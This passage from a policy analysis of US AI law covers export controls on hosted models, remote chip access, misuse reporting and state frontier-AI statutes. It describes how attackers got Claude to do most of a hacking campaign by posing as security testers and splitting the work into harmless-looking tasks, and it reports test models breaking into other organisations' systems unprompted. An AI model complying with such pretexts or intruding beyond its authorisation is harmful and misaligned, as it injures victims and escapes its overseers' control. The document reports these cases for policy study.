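Even if Commerce could restrict exports of Fable, using the model to answer a foreigner's question may not count as an export. Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) describes the order as stretching laws on technology transfers to cover mere use.

Export controls apply to sharing with a foreign person inside the United States only if there is a "release" of technology or source code. 15 C.F.R. § 734.15 defines a release as an inspection that reveals the technology to a foreign person, or a spoken or written exchange of it. A Fable user types a question and reads the answer without seeing the weights, architecture or source code.

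Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, finds the government's legal framework at least plausible. He separates three things Commerce might be trying to control.

- The weights are the technology itself, so they fit export law best. But a control on weights would affect only the few people who can reach them, such as Anthropic's foreign employees. It could lock out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem.
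- Some outputs might count as technology in their own right. The regulations define technology as information necessary to develop or use controlled items, and instructions for a cyberattack could qualify.
- Access to the running model is the weakest basis. Export controls have not traditionally applied to foreigners' use of American software over the internet. The House passed the Remote Access Security Act in January 2026 to extend them to remote access.

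According to Rozenshtein, Commerce would have to justify a ban on all foreign access as preventive, arguing that it must block everything because Anthropic's filters are too weak to stop the dangerous outputs. The legal question therefore depends on the disputed facts about the Amazon report.

The Harvard essay is more sceptical. It points out that the letter named the two models but no category of output, and did not identify the controlled items that the outputs might help someone develop. It also cites a 2016 rule in which BIS explained that potential access to technology is not a release, because nothing has yet been revealed. BIS has similarly treated cloud computing as a service outside the regulations.

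Commerce could reply that a hosted model is different because a foreign laboratory can train a copy on enough of its answers, a technique called distillation. The essay compares this with object code, which the regulations exclude from deemed exports even though an engineer can, with difficulty, reconstruct the source code from it. If that possibility doesn't matter for object code, it is hard to see why it should matter for a hosted model.

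This comparison is persuasive when the user is in the United States, but not when the user is abroad. The exclusion for object code applies only to deemed exports, and sending any controlled item out of the country is an export whatever its form. Commerce would still have to show that an item left the country, and because the model stays where it is, that item could only be a reply. A reply containing a working exploit might well be a controlled export, but an ordinary reply, such as one about French grammar, would not be.

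Treasury's sanctions powers are another possible legal basis, and its Russia sanctions already restrict some cloud services. But the statute behind those powers bars controls on "informational materials", a limit that the export control statute lacks. The Harvard essay concludes that no single regime clearly supports the order. That seems right for hosted access in general, although a narrower order covering weights or hacking outputs would have been much easier to defend.

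### Published software and open weights

The Harvard essay also suggests that Anthropic had a "plausible out" under § 734.7, which exempts published software. This seems to be one of its weaker arguments. Software counts as published when the public can get it without restrictions on sharing it. Fable's subscribers could get answers from the model but not the model itself, and Mythos was available only to selected partners.

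The exemption matters far more for open-weight models. Once a developer posts its weights for anyone to download, they are no longer subject to the regulations. BIS cannot then require a licence for them, even by a letter under § 744.22, because that section covers only items subject to the regulations. It is less clear whether Commerce could use a letter to stop a developer from publishing in the first place, since the regulations still cover unpublished weights.

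BIS could try to change the exemption by issuing a new rule. It already makes an exception for encryption source code, which remains subject to the regulations in electronic form even though a printed book of the same code is not. A similar exception for dangerous model weights would invite the kind of First Amendment challenge that the encryption rules faced.

### Three users

The legal questions a model raises can depend on who receives it and where. The table separates people who receive the weights from people who only use a hosted model.

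| User | Receives the weights | Uses the hosted model |
|---|---|---|
| US citizen in Paris | Export to France | No deemed export, though a reply might count as an export to France |
| French engineer in California on a work visa | Deemed export to France | Probably no release, so probably no deemed export |
| Company in Beijing | Export to China | The weights stay in the US, though a reply might count as an export to China |

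Not every export needs a licence. Now that 4E091 is gone and the June order has been lifted, the citizen and the engineer probably wouldn't need one even for the weights, if the weights are EAR99.

The deemed-export rule doesn't apply to the US citizen, but if she carries model weights on a laptop from California to Paris, that is still an export. Whether the June order barred her from using Fable depended on its exact scope. Anthropic described a ban on access by foreign nationals, which would not have applied to her. Dawn reported that the order also banned exports to destinations worldwide, which might have covered replies sent to her in Paris. In practice, she lost access along with everyone else.

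The French engineer is a foreign person because a work visa does not make her a permanent resident. If she gets a green card, the deemed-export rule stops applying to her. If she had become a permanent resident of Canada before coming to California, the export would be to Canada. Her role also matters, because an Anthropic employee who opens the weight files receives the technology itself, while a customer sees only the model's replies. The June order barred her in both roles.

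The company in Beijing faces the tightest rules, but they depend heavily on who it is. If Anthropic knew the company was working for Chinese military intelligence, § 744.22 would require a licence for any item subject to the regulations, with or without a letter. Serving a company on the Entity List could also require one. No current rule clearly requires a licence for an ordinary software company to use a hosted American model. Anthropic's terms bar Chinese companies, so its contract currently restricts such a company more clearly than export law does.

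### An untested power

No court has decided whether the June order was lawful. According to The Next Web (2026), Legion LegalTech, an American company that had built its platform on Fable, sued in federal court in Washington on 23 June to have the order vacated. Legion argued that Commerce had exceeded the export control statute, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). It dropped the case after Anthropic restored access, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, published by its law firm, Spencer Fane.

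Another company that sued would face the same timing problem. It may lose customers every day while the court considers the case, and Commerce can end the case by lifting the order. The 2018 Act also exempts decisions made under it from the statute that usually governs judicial review of agency decisions, so a challenger must argue mainly that the department exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution.

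The power is therefore useful to the government even if it would lose in court. Kessler told the House committee that companies now realise BIS has tools to restrict their models if they stay outside the voluntary testing scheme under Executive Order 14409. Within weeks of the shutdown, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at the government's request, according to Sobhan. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the process was not "optimal".

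Supporters of these letters can point to their speed. If a model could help a foreign intelligence service attack hospitals next week, a rule with a 60-day comment period would come too late. The June order removed the models within hours, which no voluntary framework can guarantee.

But export law is poorly suited to preventing misuse in general, because its restrictions depend on users' nationality and location. An American criminal in Ohio is not a foreign person, and nothing crosses a border when he uses a model hosted in Virginia. The June order stopped people like him only because Anthropic couldn't tell them apart from foreigners. If providers can verify nationality in the future, the next order could do nothing to stop domestic misuse.

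Private letters also give other developers no standard to follow. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the committee, complained that the government was making major policy through letters to individual companies instead of rules that apply equally to all. Anthropic supports letting the government block unsafe releases, as long as a statute sets out a fair and transparent process. Kessler expects more rules on frontier models, but he told the committee that more regulation does not necessarily mean more national security.

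### Remote access to chips

The next major export rule was about chips. A Chinese company that cannot import advanced American chips can rent them in a data centre abroad, such as in Malaysia, and use them over the internet. A January 2026 BIS licensing rule already required applicants, in some cases, to list remote users from China and several other countries, and required the recipient of the chips to screen out prohibited users.

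The new rule took effect on 19 November 2026. It adds § 744.24, which requires a licence to export, re-export or transfer advanced chips if the seller knows the chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to certain companies. These are companies headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, including China.

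"Significant" means more than 12,000,000 units of total processing performance (TPP). A chip's TPP is roughly its speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it processes. Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip, performs about 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers:

990 × 16 ≈ 15,800 TPP per chip

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips.

At 40% of capacity, 760 H100s would take about a year to match the main training run of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and more than ten years to reach 10^26 operations. The threshold therefore accommodates smaller customers while restricting the clusters a company would need to train a leading model in a reasonable time. Running or adapting an existing model takes fewer chips.

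Morrison Foerster explains that linked data centres count as one if they share resources and work as a unified whole, so an operator can't avoid the rule just by splitting a large cluster between two buildings. The rule also covers later changes of use, such as when a data centre buys chips for local customers and then rents them to a Chinese company. Data centres that were already providing this much computing power have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence or face future export restrictions.

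The same rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because BIS sees a risk of diversion there. It exempts qualifying American-owned buyers, subject to reporting. According to CyberScoop's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026), the result is considerably more scrutiny of sales to third-party data centres.

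BIS (2026) announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written the rule. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who said they had "never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS". This suggests that BIS may not be the only agency worth approaching to seek a change. The public can comment on the rule until 19 January 2027.

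The rule affects models indirectly, by making it harder for Chinese companies to train their own large models on American chips abroad, including models that learn from American ones. But its licence requirement applies to chips, not to weights or to a subscription to a hosted model. A company in Beijing could trigger the requirement by renting 1,000 H100s in Malaysia, but not by using an American model hosted in Virginia. The requirement also appears not to cover a Chinese company that rents chips inside the United States, because those chips have not been exported.

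## Detecting, reporting and punishing misuse after release

If a man in Ohio uses an American model to break into a local clinic's network, stopping him depends on whether someone notices, tells the clinic or the police, and gives prosecutors enough evidence to charge him. Export controls don't prevent this kind of domestic misuse. The provider has the best chance of noticing if he uses a hosted model, but if he has downloaded the model, the clinic's IT manager may be the first to notice.

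### A hacking campaign on a hosted model

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a group using Claude Code, its programming tool, to attack other organisations' computers. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group targeted roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies, and broke into a handful of them.

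1. First requests. The operators told Claude that they worked for security firms and were testing clients' defences. They divided the attack into small technical jobs, such as scanning a network or checking a password, each of which looked legitimate by itself.
2. Attack. Claude did an estimated 80 to 90% of the tactical work. In one example it spent one to four hours finding a flaw, writing code to exploit it and exploring the system behind it. A human operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the attack.
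3. Detection. The operators' cover story worked for a while, but the sustained activity eventually gave them away.
4. Response. Over the next ten days, Anthropic banned accounts as it identified them, warned affected organisations "as appropriate" and worked with the authorities.
5. Publication. The public report appeared in November, about two months after detection.

Claude also fabricated some results, including passwords that did not work, which made the operators' work harder. Anthropic names no suspects and reports no arrests, which is unsurprising because American prosecutors rarely get custody of hackers who work for the Chinese government.

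Anthropic decided for itself whom to tell and when. It could apparently have closed the accounts and said nothing without breaking any general federal reporting law.

### What changes when the attacker downloads a model

The same campaign would have looked very different if the group had run an open-weight model on its own machines.

| Stage | Hosted model | Downloaded model |
|---|---|---|
| First suspicious request | The provider can flag or refuse it | Only the user sees it |
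| Repeated requests | The provider can connect accounts and look for patterns | No one outside the group sees them |
| Stopping the user | The provider can ban accounts and improve its filters | The developer cannot withdraw the model |
| First likely report | From the provider, the victim or another company | From the victim or a security firm |
| Evidence for prosecutors | Prompts, payment details and login records, as well as traces on the victim's systems | Seized computers and traces on the victim's systems |

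Some users fall between the two columns. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Guardrails Under Test* notes that people can also run open-weight models through a cloud company. That company may know who is paying and could choose to monitor the prompts, but the model's original developer would still see nothing.

Versions of open models that lack safeguards are easy to find. ThreatDown, a security vendor, counted more than 6,000 models on the hosting platform Hugging Face whose publishers had labelled them "uncensored" or something similar. Users downloaded them 22 million times in 30 days. The rate of new releases rose from 75 a month in July 2025 to 822 a month in April 2026. These figures measure availability better than misuse, because one person can download the same model many times and many people want an uncensored model for fiction or research.

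Many attackers still choose hosted models, perhaps because these models are more capable or convenient. In June 2026, OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* described two groups of accounts, probably from China, that used ChatGPT to write posts criticising American technology policy. OpenAI found this odd, since Chinese strategy for such operations emphasises open-weight models that operators run locally. Groups that follow that strategy would not appear in OpenAI's records.

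### What developers' threat reports count

OpenAI disrupted and reported more than 40 networks between February 2024 and October 2025, according to *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (Nimmo, 2025). Anthropic studied 832 accounts that it had banned for hacking-related misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. About 560 of them (67.3%) had used AI for offensive tools such as malware, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026).

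Neither number measures how common misuse is. A network may contain dozens of accounts, a single criminal may open several, and both companies can count only what they catch. A rise in bans could mean more misuse or better detection. The 67.3% describes only banned accounts, so the share of all malicious users who write malware may be different.

The published case studies are even more selective. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers December 2025 to August 2026, warns that its cases are the most notable and novel ones and "aren't typical misuse". They include:

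- a Russian espionage group that targeted more than 20 organisations, and whose AI agents rebuilt its malware whenever security software detected it;
- an extortion group that broke into a software provider and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers;
- a member of the same criminal collective who used a stolen access key for about three weeks to attack other organisations through Claude.

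Banning known criminals is not enough, because the traffic sent with the stolen key appeared to come from a legitimate customer. The same report also covers biological misuse. According to WDBO, Anthropic blocked research that could have led to biological weapons.

Providers often need outside help. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes a network in Cambodia that used ChatGPT for romance, investment and gambling scams, and to impersonate the police. OpenAI began investigating after a lead from WhatsApp, then banned the accounts and shared information with other companies and the authorities. The scammers' messages suggest that they contacted hundreds of people and that some lost thousands of dollars, but OpenAI could not verify the losses.

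In another case, an outside company, the Israeli startup Gambit Security, was the first to publicly reveal that someone had used Claude for about a month to steal tax and voter data from Mexican government agencies, according to Claims Journal's *Hacker Used Anthropic’s Claude to Steal Sensitive Mexican Data* (2026).

Attackers also spread their work across several tools. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) says they may use different models at different stages. Lawfare describes one hacker who used models from Anthropic and OpenAI to attack at least 14 companies. Each developer saw at most its own part of that campaign.

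Google has a somewhat wider view because it also owns Mandiant, a firm that investigates computer break-ins. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) combines evidence from those investigations with records of how people use its Gemini model. In May 2026, Google said it had, for the first time, found an attacker with a zero-day exploit that it believes AI helped to develop. A zero-day exploit attacks a flaw that the software's maker does not know about. The attacker planned to use the exploit widely, and Google thinks that finding it may have prevented this.

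The companies' conclusions have become more worrying. Nimmo wrote in October 2025 that attackers were using AI to speed up old methods and were not gaining new offensive abilities from OpenAI's models. Eleven months later, Anthropic described individuals running campaigns that would have needed many skilled operators a year earlier. Models improved a lot in between, so the change is plausible, but a selection of cases from two companies is too little evidence to measure its size. Developers also have reasons to select some cases over others. Both campaigns in OpenAI's June report concerned American AI or technology policy, and OpenAI linked one to false claims about itself. OpenAI judged that neither attracted much genuine attention.

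### The criminal laws in Executive Order 14409

Suppose the man in Ohio breaks into the clinic's network, steals patient records and uses them to apply for loans. Prosecutors could use all three statutes named in Section 4 of Executive Order 14409.

| Statute | Conduct in the Ohio case | Usual maximum sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Computer intrusion, 18 U.S.C. 1030 | Breaking into the network and taking the records | 1 to 10 years for most first offences, depending on the purpose and damage |
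| Identity fraud, 18 U.S.C. 1028 | Using patients' personal details to commit a crime | 5 or 15 years |
| Wire fraud, 18 U.S.C. 1343 | Lying to lenders over the internet to get money | 20 years, or 30 if the fraud affects a bank |

None of these offences requires AI. A Canadian hacker pleaded guilty to computer fraud, wire fraud and aggravated identity theft after extorting a cloud storage company's customers. The case had no reported AI role, but he would have faced the same charges if a chatbot had written his code. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Canadian Man Pleads Guilty to Hacking U.S. Cloud Storage Provider*, the identity theft charge alone carries a minimum of two years in prison.

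Section 4, which remains in force, directs the Attorney General to prioritise enforcement, but it creates no new crime and does not increase these sentences. Its wording in the order published by the White House is narrower than the list of statutes suggests. It applies to people who use AI to break into or damage a computer, or who use AI during a break-in to further another crime. It does not cover a romance scammer who uses a chatbot but never hacks anything. A March 2026 order covers more of these cases by directing the Attorney General to prioritise cyber-enabled fraud, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026).

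Two sentences from autumn 2026 show how prosecutors handle fraud with AI:

- In October, a federal judge in New York sentenced Michael Smith to 18 months in prison for defrauding music streaming platforms and musicians of royalties, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *North Carolina Man Sentenced To 18 Months In Prison* (2026). He had used automated accounts to play AI-generated songs.
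- In November, a federal judge sentenced a Florida man who had used AI cloning software to impersonate a popular streamer. He had tricked the creators of a cryptocurrency out of about $260,000 for a fake endorsement, as Phillips (2026), in *Florida man who used AI to impersonate popular online streamer*, reported.

Neither case is good evidence that section 4 has changed anything, because both involved deception rather than break-ins, and prosecutors had charged Smith in September 2024, long before the order.

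### Why the developer is seldom a defendant

Criminal liability usually depends on what the accused knew. Just Security explains that most ordinary federal crimes require a person to act "knowingly", meaning with awareness of the facts that make the conduct criminal. Some require "wilful" conduct, where the person also knows that the act is unlawful. A company that runs a chatbot knows, at most, that some of its millions of customers are criminals, whereas a man who breaks into a clinic in Ohio knows what he is doing.

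Prosecutors can also charge someone who helps with a crime, but only if the helper intended it to succeed. A company that sold a model specifically for robbing clinics would be at risk of prosecution, though poor filters alone usually wouldn't put it at risk. The clinic would also struggle to sue the company under the computer-intrusion statute, which bars claims for negligent software design.

AI agents complicate this because they may carry out the forbidden step themselves. In Amazon v. Perplexity, a court considered whether an AI agent that helps a user navigate a website breaks the computer-intrusion law. Ropes & Gray's *In Law360, Attorneys Examine What Amazon v. Perplexity Decision Means* (2026) reports that the court held, on the facts presented, that the user was the one accessing the site. The result may depend on whether the user's device or the AI company's servers contact the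 website, so a developer whose agent runs entirely on its own servers should not rely too heavily on the decision.

A developer comes much closer to being the defendant when there is no criminal user. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had broken into Hugging Face's systems without direct human instruction, and Anthropic soon disclosed similar intrusions into three organisations. These incidents are not misuse, since nobody intended the harm, but Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026) ask in *AI Gone Rogue* whether the companies could be liable under the computer-intrusion law.

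### The Take It Down Act

Congress has legislated directly on one kind of misuse. The Take It Down Act, which President Trump signed on 19 May 2025, covers intimate images published without the subject's consent, including fakes made with AI.

1. Whom and what does it reach? It reaches people who knowingly publish such images, and "covered platforms" that host them. Orrick's *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026) describes these platforms broadly as websites, apps and online services that provide a forum for content from users.
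2. What does it require? Platforms must have a clear process for removal requests. After a valid request, a platform has 48 hours to remove the image and any identical copies it knows of.
3. Who checks? The Justice Department prosecutes people who publish the images. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer-protection agency, enforces the platforms' duties. It takes complaints through a dedicated website, according to the FTC's *TAKE IT DOWN Act enforcement starts now* (2026).
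4. What follows a breach? A person who publishes an image of an adult can face up to two years in prison, or three if the image shows a child. A platform can face a civil penalty of $53,088 per violation. If a platform ignored 1,000 valid requests and each counted as a violation, the total could reach about $53 million.

Both parts are now in force. The criminal ban applied immediately, and the platform duties began a year later, on 19 May 2026, according to IAPP's *TAKE IT DOWN Act*. The first person convicted under the Act, a 37-year-old man from Columbus, Ohio, had used more than 120 AI platforms and models, according to Developments Today's *A federal anti-deepfake regime is moving from statute to platform enforcement*. A ban by any one provider would therefore hardly have slowed him down.

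The Act punishes publishing an image or threatening to publish one, but it doesn't require the developer of an image model to block the request that produces it. A social network that hosts such images is a covered platform, but a generator that returns them only to the person who asked for them probably isn't. The victim also has to find the image before requesting its removal. The removal duty extends only to identical copies, so the victim may have to start again if someone crops the image or generates a new one.

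A 48-hour deadline also encourages platforms to remove images with little checking. The Act has no specific penalty for false requests, so people could use it against lawful images they dislike. Enforcement may also be uneven, as CyberScoop reports that experts question whether the FTC has the resources to enforce the law and how it will set its priorities. Even so, the Act gives victims a deadline they can hold a platform to, which none of the voluntary frameworks does.

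### Checks on DNA orders and cloud customers

Some controls work even when nobody can see how a person used a model. Someone who gets instructions for making a virus may still need to order its DNA. A synthesis company can compare the order with the sequences of known pathogens and toxins, and check that the customer has a legitimate reason to buy it. If something looks wrong, the company can ask questions, refuse the order or call the FBI. These checks apply whether the customer used a hosted model, a downloaded one or a textbook.

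Federal screening policy has relied mainly on conditions attached to research funding. A 2024 White House framework told federally funded researchers to buy synthetic DNA only from companies that screen orders. In May 2025, Executive Order 14292 gave the White House science office 90 days to revise or replace the framework. The order also called for enforcement terms that could cut off violators' federal life-science funding for up to five years. The office missed the deadline and had published no replacement by the end of 2025. The AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for real enforcement of screening and for DNA companies to share data, so that a customer refused by one company could not simply go to another.

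A funding condition does not apply to a buyer who spends private money, or to someone who already owns a machine that makes DNA. AI can also help people evade screening. In October 2025, a team led by Microsoft researchers reported in *Science* that AI protein-design tools could rewrite the sequences of toxins so that screening software missed many of them. After its makers updated it, the screening software caught about 97% of the versions most likely to work. Screening therefore needs regular updates, but it remains one of the few checks that could stop a biological attack after a model has leaked.

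Cloud companies could make a similar check on people who rent computing power. In January 2024, the Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have required American cloud providers to:

- verify the identity of their foreign customers and keep records of how they did it;
- report foreign customers who trained large AI models that could help with malicious hacking.

The first duty came from an executive order that President Trump signed in January 2021. The second came from Executive Order 14110 and lost that basis when he revoked the order in January 2025. The department had not issued a final rule by the end of 2025. Whether this proposal or the DNA framework is now binding depends on any later action, which can be checked in the Federal Register.

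Identity checks would help investigators trace a foreign group that rented servers to run a downloaded model. They would help less with the man in Ohio, who is not a foreign customer, or with anyone who can run a model on a home computer. A careful group could also rent through a front company. The November 2026 export rule on remote access does not fill this gap, because it concerns chips for large data centres.

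### Whether developers must report misuse

No general federal law appears to require a developer to tell the government that someone has misused its model. Executive Order 14409 contains no such duty. The reporting rules under Executive Order 14110 covered training and test results, and they ended when that order did. The federal offence of concealing a felony (18 U.S.C. 4) requires an active step to hide the crime, so failing to report misuse is not enough.

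The main exception is child sexual abuse material. Under 18 U.S.C. 2258A, online service providers that learn of apparent material of this kind must report it to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, a nonprofit that passes reports to the police, but they do not have to search for it. A large provider that knowingly fails to report can be fined up to $850,000 for a first offence. The law was written for communication and storage services, and it is not settled whether it applies to every kind of AI tool, but leading developers do send reports.

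A broader reporting duty would help most in cases like the one Lawfare described, where one hacker used two companies' models. If both companies had to report, an agency could connect the accounts and warn the next victim. The duty would also improve public statistics on misuse, because developers could no longer publish only the cases they found interesting.

Privacy is the most serious objection. People tell chatbots about their illnesses, marriages and legal problems, and they may stop if they expect the company to pass suspicious conversations to the police. Federal privacy law restricts when communication services can voluntarily give the government the contents of messages, with exceptions for emergencies that threaten someone's life. A law that forced companies to search every conversation would also invite a challenge under the Fourth Amendment, because a court might treat them as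 agents of the police.

False alarms could be very common. Imagine a provider with 10 million accounts, of which 1,000 belong to serious criminals. Its filter catches 90% of the criminals and wrongly flags only 0.1% of everyone else:

criminals flagged = 0.9 × 1,000 = 900

innocent users flagged = 0.001 × 9,999,000 ≈ 10,000

Only about one flagged account in twelve would belong to a criminal. Many of the others might belong to security professionals, whose honest explanations would sound just like the cover story that the Chinese group told Claude. Even when an account is used for crime, the account holder may not be the person most responsible. OpenAI found signs that some people in the Cambodian scam network were victims of human trafficking.

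These problems are much smaller if the duty begins only after a company's own investigators have confirmed serious misuse. Anthropic's 832 bans over about a year average roughly 16 a week. Most of them probably would not need a report, and the company had already summarised what each account did. A large developer could handle the extra work. A small one might not have investigators, and a duty that depends on what a company knows gives it a reason not to look for misuse. Congress could weaken that incentive by requiring large providers to monitor for a short list of severe harms, though this would bring back some of the privacy problem.

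A workable federal reporting duty would cover confirmed, serious cases, such as an attack on a hospital or an attempt to make a biological weapon. The developer's first report could describe the method and likely victims but leave out the user's conversations, which police would need a warrant to get. Some states already require developers to report certain incidents. But neither state nor federal reporting duties would reveal much about misuse of downloaded models, because their developers have no records of it.

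## What state laws require of frontier developers

No general federal law requires developers to report misuse or stolen weights. California and New York have passed laws that require large developers to publish safety plans and report certain incidents. California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) has been in force since 1 January 2026, and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Both laws leave a large gap because developers don't have to report stolen weights until the theft results in death or injury.

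California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act are both milder than their first versions. SB 53 followed a stricter bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). In New York, Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 only after legislators agreed to change it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that she had objected that the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity". The amendment, which she signed on 27 March 2026, replaced the original text with one very close to California's. Summaries written before then are outdated, including those that mention penalties of up to $30 million.

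### Which developers and dangers the laws cover

Both laws apply to a "frontier developer", meaning anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations, including those used in later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Most of the duties fall only on a "large frontier developer", which together with its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. A new laboratory with billions in investment but little revenue would not count as large, even if its model were very dangerous.

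The duties concern "catastrophic risk", which California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model doing one of three things:

- giving expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
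- carrying out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, "with no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision";
- evading the control of its developer or user.

Information that people can already find elsewhere in a similar form does not count, unless the other source is also an AI model.

This definition covers biological misuse well but leaves out much of the hacking that developers have reported. In the espionage campaign that Anthropic detected in 2025, a human operator briefly reviewed Claude's findings and approved the attack. A court would have to decide whether that review was "meaningful" oversight. If it was, the same method could cause $5 billion in damage without meeting the hacking part of the definition. Ordinary fraud and fake sexual images fall far below the thresholds.

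### Safety frameworks and weight security

A large developer must publish a framework that explains how it tests for catastrophic risk, which results it treats as dangerous, what safeguards it applies and how it uses outside assessors. The framework must also cover the "cybersecurity practices" that protect unreleased weights from theft by insiders or outsiders. Neither law sets a minimum level of security, so a developer could comply by describing controls at only SL2, the second of RAND's five security levels.

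The developer must then follow the framework it has written, so a voluntary promise becomes enforceable once it is included. The developer can still change the framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Anthropic's decision in February 2026 to drop its pause commitment would have been lawful under such a rule, because Anthropic announced and explained the change.

Every frontier developer must publish a short transparency report when it releases a new model. For smaller developers, the report mainly lists the model's release date, languages, intended uses and restrictions. Large developers must also summarize their risk assessments. Both laws define release to include letting others copy or modify a model, so a developer that publishes a model's weights must also publish a report. Neither law restricts publishing weights.

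SB 53 and the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, the amended RAISE Act, differ mainly in their deadlines and administration.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) |
|---|---|---|
| Report of a critical safety incident | To the Office of Emergency Services, within 15 days of discovery | To an office in the Department of Financial Services, within 72 hours of determining or reasonably believing that one has occurred |
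| Incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | To the police or another suitable authority, within 24 hours | Same |
| Risks from the developer's internal use of its models | Summary to the state, normally every three months | Same |
| Registration | None | Large developers file a statement of owners and contacts every two years, or pay $1,000 a day |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one |
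| Who can sue for it | The Attorney General | The Attorney General |
| Staff who raise concerns | Protection against retaliation | No provision in the Act |

The main penalties in both laws apply only to large developers. A smaller company that trained a model using more than 10^26 operations would have to report incidents but would face no fine under these provisions for failing to do so. The fines are small even for large developers, since $1 million is less than 0.2% of any such company's revenue.

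### A large developer discovers a theft

Suppose a developer with $2 billion in revenue has trained a model with 3 × 10^26 operations. On 1 March 2027 it discovers that an intruder has copied the weights, and it has no sign that the theft has hurt anyone.

The developer owes neither state an incident report for the theft. Both laws count unauthorised access to weights, or their modification or theft, as a "critical safety incident" only if it "results in death or bodily injury". The theft does not fit the other three kinds of incident either: harm from a catastrophic risk that has come true, loss of control that causes death or injury, and a model that deceives its developer in a way that raises catastrophic risk. The weights may well be worth more than $1 billion, and both laws count intangible property, but the definition of catastrophic risk requires the model itself to do something harmful,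 which it does not do when a person copies its weights.

The position changes if someone uses the stolen model to hurt people.

1. On 20 March, a criminal gang uses the model to shut down a hospital's computers, and a patient suffers an injury as a result.
2. At 9 a.m. on 22 March, investigators tell the developer that the gang used its stolen model. The theft is now a critical safety incident.
3. By 9 a.m. on 23 March, the developer must tell the police or another suitable authority if the incident still puts people in imminent danger.
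4. By 9 a.m. on 25 March, it must report to New York.
5. By 6 April, it must report to California.

Read literally, the 24-hour rule does not apply when a theft first puts people in danger, although it seems as if it should. The rule covers only critical safety incidents, and a theft does not qualify as one until someone has been hurt. The developer might also never learn about the injury, because the thieves run the model on their own machines.

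If the gang had instead stolen $900 million from banks without injuring anyone, the developer would not have had to report it. If the gang had stolen more than $1 billion, the developer's duty to report would have depended on how closely the gang supervised the model.

On 1 March, the developer would still have to follow the procedures in its own framework, and it could not mislead the public about how it manages catastrophic risk. If the investigation found that the developer had never installed the controls it described, either Attorney General could sue over that failure. If the developer were publicly listed, federal securities rules would also require it to disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that the incident was material to investors.

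An employee could also tell the authorities. California protects staff who work on these risks if they have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to the public from a catastrophic risk. They can go to the Attorney General or a federal authority before anyone gets hurt. For these employee protections, the full text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines a critical safety incident more broadly than it does for company reporting, and includes a theft of weights that leads to property loss.

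Both states considered a wider rule. SB 1047 and the original RAISE Act would have required developers to report a theft of weights that demonstrably increased the risk of serious harm, even if no one had been injured. New York can partly restore this rule without new legislation, because the amended Act lets its office consider additional reporting requirements that would help safety and transparency. A rule on thefts of unreleased weights would be an obvious candidate, though a developer might argue that the office cannot use a general power to undo a limit that the legislature wrote into the definition.

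### A small developer below the threshold

Suppose a company with 40 employees and $30 million in revenue trains an efficient model with 5 × 10^24 operations, a twentieth of the threshold, and publishes the weights. The company's own tests suggest the model is good at finding software flaws.

The company is not a frontier developer, so neither law requires it to publish a framework, issue a transparency report or register. Neither would require it to report an incident, even if someone used the model to kill people. SB 53 encourages voluntary incident reports about models below the threshold, but only from frontier developers. SB 53's special whistleblower protection also does not cover the company's staff.

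The result would probably be the same if the company had started from someone else's published model. A frontier developer is a person who "has used, or intends to use" the necessary computing power, which suggests that a company counts only what it uses itself. Anyone who removes the safeguards from a very large open model would therefore usually remain outside both laws. The text is less clear than it should be, because the definition of a frontier *model* counts the computing power used for both the original training run and later modifications.

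California's legislators acknowledged the gap in SB 53, writing that models from smaller companies, or from companies behind the frontier, might pose catastrophic risks in future and that the state might then need another law. The state's Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027 whether to update the definitions. That review will come late for open-weight models, since strong ones such as DeepSeek-V4-Pro already fall well below the threshold.

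### SB 53 in its first year

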